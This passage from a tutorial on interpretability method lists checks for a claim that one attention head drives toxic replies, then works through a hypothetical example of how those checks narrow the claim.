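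| The head ranked first by chance | Measure it again on prompts not used in the search | "Head 12.3 was the strongest candidate in an exploratory search" |
| Many heads would do as well | Patch random heads from the same and nearby layers | "Patching any of several heads makes an insult more likely" |
| The effect depends on the rest of the network | Run both denoising and noising | "Head 12.3 has this effect when the rest of the network is processing a civil prompt" |
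| The patch works through a dormant pathway | Look for later neurons active only in the patched run, and hold them at their ordinary values | "Patching head 12.3 can produce insults by a route that ordinary prompts don't use" |
| Other heads do the same job | Remove the head again after removing other candidates | "Head 12.3 is one of several heads that can contribute" |
| The patch only makes the polite word less likely | Record each word's log probability and score complete replies for toxicity | "Patching head 12.3 makes one polite opening less likely" |
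| The result depends on the wording or the replacement value | Use new templates, and repeat the removal with average activations | "The effect holds for these templates and this replacement" |

Suppose the researcher runs all the checks. On new prompts, the recovery falls to 0.33, so the search had inflated it somewhat. With matched topics, it falls to 0.20, so topic accounted for part of the original effect. Patching any of 99 random heads from nearby layers recovers at most 0.04. No later neuron is active only in the patched run, and the effect on topic-matched prompts is similar with new templates.

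Removing head 12.3 from the hostile run lowers the metric by only 6% of the total effect. Once two other heads have been removed, removing head 12.3 lowers it by a further 18%, which suggests that those heads normally make up for its loss. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages gives similar figures. The researcher then scores complete replies to the matched prompts. The model replies toxically to 4% of the civil prompts, 24% of the hostile prompts, and 8% of the civil prompts when the patch is applied.

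The researcher can then write: "On matched hostile and civil prompts from the templates we tested, copying head 12.3's output from the hostile run into the civil run raised toxic replies from 4% to 8%. Removing the head from the hostile run had little effect unless we also removed two other heads."
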